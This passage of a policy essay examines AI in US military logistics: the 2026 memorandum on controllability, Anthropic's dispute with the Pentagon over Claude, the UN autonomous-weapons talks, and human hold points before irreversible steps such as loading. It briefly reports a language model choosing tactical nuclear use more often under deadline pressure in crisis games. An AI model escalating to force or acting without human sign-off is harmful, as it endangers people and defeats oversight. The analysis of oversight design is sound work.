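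Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum favors caution or speed. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes it as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes it as one of two June directives that signal a more cautious stance. The text supports both readings, since it directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI but also requires the AI to be reliable, robust and controllable.

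The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A supervisor on the loop could satisfy that definition without approving anything in advance. This would be reasonable for a draft load plan, which planners can correct in minutes, but much less reasonable for a loaded ship, where a mistake noticed after loading may take two weeks to correct.

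The memorandum's requirements apply to all AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt, not just AI in weapons. It also ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems, due within the same 90 days. If that policy covers load-planning agents, it could be a better place for rules on them than a directive about weapons.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While the government was rewriting its own rules, Anthropic tried to set contractual limits on Claude, its model inside Maven. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company had to allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

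Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. This is a serious argument, because a company that builds a model may know more about its failures than a commander does. The Pentagon also has a strong case. Elected officials answer to voters for how the military fights, and a commander who depends on a program needs to know that its supplier won't withdraw it during a battle.

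According to the Associated Press, Trump tried to end the federal government's use of Claude. Hegseth moved to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a status meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems. The Pentagon also ended a $200 million contract. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge blocked the label. The ruling didn't oblige the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's conditions.

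The June memorandum then turned much of the Pentagon's position into policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions for up to a year.

Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have affected most of the steps before launch. A model that proposes a load-out, books a crane or directs a crew to power up a particular missile is not a fully autonomous weapon as long as people select the targets. The dispute was about an important use of AI, but even if Anthropic had won it completely, Claude could still have planned every ship's load-out.

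A contract could include narrower limits, such as allowing a model to read ammunition records but forbidding it to change them without a named officer's approval. The supplier would struggle to check compliance on a classified network, and under the memorandum it couldn't keep a switch to turn the model off if the military broke the agreement. The supplier could train the model to refuse to make unapproved changes, but the Pentagon might regard the refusals as preventing the system's use.

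The supplier could still sue or decline to renew the contract, and the Pentagon could then buy a different model. By June, court filings had revealed that the Pentagon was also using Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, within Maven during the Iran war. Contract terms can limit how the military uses one company's product, but the government would have to adopt its own rule to limit a step such as loading for every model.

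### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so any participating country could block a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

Before the latest conference, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups called for countries to negotiate a binding protocol within a year.

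The conference, which the convention holds every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Countries agreed to let the experts develop an instrument over two years and recommend whether to make it binding, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier.

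Russia obstructed tougher limits by dragging out the talks, and the United States did not support binding rules either, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting. The two-year mandate therefore continues the talks without resolving the disagreement that prevented a treaty.

Even a binding treaty might not cover most logistics software. The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Those rules would not cover a program that loads too few interceptors onto a ship.

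The experts could use their two years to say how early human judgement has to begin. Davidovic notes that the policy discussions have called for human judgement when forces deploy a weapon, or before. If "before" included the analysis that produces a target list, the instrument could cover some uses of Maven and similar agents. Including load-outs would be harder to justify in a treaty about autonomous weapons, since a navy can also get a load-out wrong when it plans by hand.

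### The duty to take precautions

The law of war applies to AI with or without a new treaty. Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. These duties apply however autonomous a weapon is, and they applied at Minab, where crews fired ordinary Tomahawks.

The duty to take precautions covers some steps that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Checking a target is a precaution, so the duty covers the software and people that prepare a target list. It can also cover the choice of ship if one ship has a missile that would do less damage to the houses around a target.

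A planner who fills a destroyer's launch cells months before a war isn't planning an attack on any particular building, but the load-out affects which precautions are feasible later. Suppose a target stands beside a clinic, and a smaller warhead would spare the clinic. If the planner loaded only large warheads, the commander can fire a large one, call another ship or leave the target alone. The commander has to choose lawfully among these options. The planner has already removed the best option, and may never learn about the clinic.

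The duty to take feasible precautions has another weakness as a safeguard against software errors. People usually wait until after an attack to examine whether precautions were feasible, and the examination can take a long time or stay secret. A rule that stops the work until someone has checked it can prevent the harm, if that person checks it properly.

### Human control over nuclear use

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are known to have said that humans will keep control of nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France made the commitment in 2022, and China made it in a joint statement with the United States in November 2024. These commitments cover release and perhaps the orders just before it. But a military can raise its alert level, take warheads out of storage and load them on bombers without anyone deciding to use them. A promise about use wouldn't have applied to the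 airmen at Minot, who loaded six warheads by accident.

Human control over the launch order doesn't undo the effects of earlier orders. Suppose a warning program recommends putting bombers on alert, a scheduling program arranges for crews to load them, and a general quickly approves both. Only the national leader can order a launch, so the government has kept its promise of human control. But a rival may see the loaded bombers and load its own, which leaves both leaders with less time and more reason to expect an attack.

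The public text of the June memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although the classified annex it called for might. Directive 3000.09 has no separate provision on nuclear alerts. A promise covering the earlier steps might bar software from raising the alert level or ordering a warhead out of storage without a named officer's approval. Moving a warhead is slow, so the approval would add little delay.

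Other countries would find such a promise hard to verify. A satellite can photograph crews loading a bomber, but the picture doesn't show whether a person or a program gave the order. The same problem affects any promise about who orders a launch. A government would still have a selfish reason to keep the wider promise, since keeping it would reduce the risk of alarming a rival by mistake.

### Widening the definition

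One way to close the gap would be to change what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, including the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Tan recommends smaller changes, asking the Pentagon to explain how tightly bounded a "specific target group" has to be and where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps belong in its categories.

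Tan points out that the Iran war already involved AI in parts of the kill chain before and after aiming and firing. A wider definition would bring some of that software under the directive's rules on testing and clear displays. It would also give lawmakers a specific list of programs to ask about.

The change would do less than its supporters might hope unless the Pentagon also revised the exemptions. A person approves Maven's recommendations, so the Pentagon could classify a kill chain built around Maven as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. The change would also leave out stocks, load-outs and loading, because the kill chain starts with finding a target.

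But removing the exemptions would give senior officials too many reviews. US Transportation Command's data scientists built about 33 apps in the first two weeks of the Iran war. If each had needed approval before development and again before use, three senior officials would have faced about 66 reviews for two weeks of work at one command. They would probably have approved most of them without reading much, or staff would have gone back to spreadsheets.

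### Hold points before steps that are hard to undo

At a hold point, work stops until someone signs for it to continue. The same rule applies whether an AI agent, an optimiser or a lieutenant produced the plan, so nobody has to classify the software. The best places for hold points are just before steps that are slow to reverse, such as sending missiles to another ocean, loading the first canister or taking a nuclear warhead out of storage. A base might also require a signature before it gives an agent write access to its ammunition records.

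Davidovic's proposal to build some rules into an agent's control program would work well here. The program could block the order to the depot until the signature arrived, so that the agent couldn't treat a missing reply as approval. The person signing would need to see what each affected ship would lose and some evidence from outside the plan, such as a count of the canisters.

The usual objection to checks is that they take time. This matters far more at some steps than at others. In the table, the two months for moving stocks and the day for checking them are assumptions. The other times come from the Minot missile check, the estimate for filling an empty destroyer, and the examples of a supervisor and a low-flying missile.

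| Hold point | Time for the check | Time for the step, or until impact | Check as a share of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before moving stocks to another theatre | 1 day | 60 days | 1.7% |
| Before loading a destroyer | 45 minutes | 48 hours | 1.6% |
| Before launching an interceptor | 45 seconds | 83 seconds | 54% |

A hold point before every interceptor launch could cause a delay that gets a crew killed. Delay is a weak objection to a check before loading, which adds less than an hour to two days of work. Supporters of faster planning sometimes justify speed at every step by pointing out that air defence crews have only seconds to act. The table shows why they should have to justify it separately for each step.

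The delays can still add up. If one officer has to check ten destroyers in turn, the last ship waits seven and a half hours for the officer's signature. A port would need several qualified people, and it would need them most in a crisis, when everyone is busy.

### The risk of inviting an attack

A more serious version of the objection is that an enemy could strike while the ships wait. A destroyer at a pier with its cells open is an easy target, and an enemy that knew about the hold point might time its attack for the hold.

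Suppose there is a 1% chance per day that an enemy will destroy a ship at the pier. Waiting 45 minutes for a check adds about 0.03 percentage points to that risk. If one load in 500 contains a serious error and the check catches half of these errors, it prevents a bad load in 0.1% of cases. The check is worth the extra exposure only if a bad load is at least 31% as harmful as losing the ship.

Many bad loads are less harmful than that, so in a crisis this dangerous the objection could be right. If the daily chance of an attack were 0.01%, a bad load would only have to be 0.3% as harmful as losing the ship, and the check would be easy to justify. The 1% figure is extremely high for an ordinary port visit, but it might be realistic for a base within range of an enemy that has already started firing.

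Planners can avoid most of the exposure by checking earlier. An officer can review the load-out while the ship is sailing to port, and a second person can inspect the canisters at the depot. Only a final comparison of serial numbers has to happen beside the ship, and the crew can do that for each canister while the crane sets up the next lift.

Slower loading may also make an attack less likely. A rival that expects a navy to load its whole fleet overnight has a reason to strike at the first rumour. If loading requires signatures from several people and takes days, the rival has time to wait for better information. In Payne's crisis games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons far more often when it faced a deadline. A language model's behaviour is weak evidence about governments, but this result fits the idea that time pressure encourages people to use force early.

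This benefit depends on the rival knowing about the hold points and believing that the navy will keep them. A navy that adopts them secretly gets the protection against errors but gives its rival no reassurance. If only one side adopts them, that side may fear losing a race to load.

An emergency exception would answer part of the objection. Directive 3000.09 already lets the deputy secretary waive senior reviews in urgent cases, and a fleet commander could have a similar power to suspend the check at the pier. The exception would need an expiry date, because the crews at Minot had got used to shortening their checks even without an emergency. If each suspension lasted three days and appeared in a log, the fleet's inspectors could see which port had started to suspend the check routinely.
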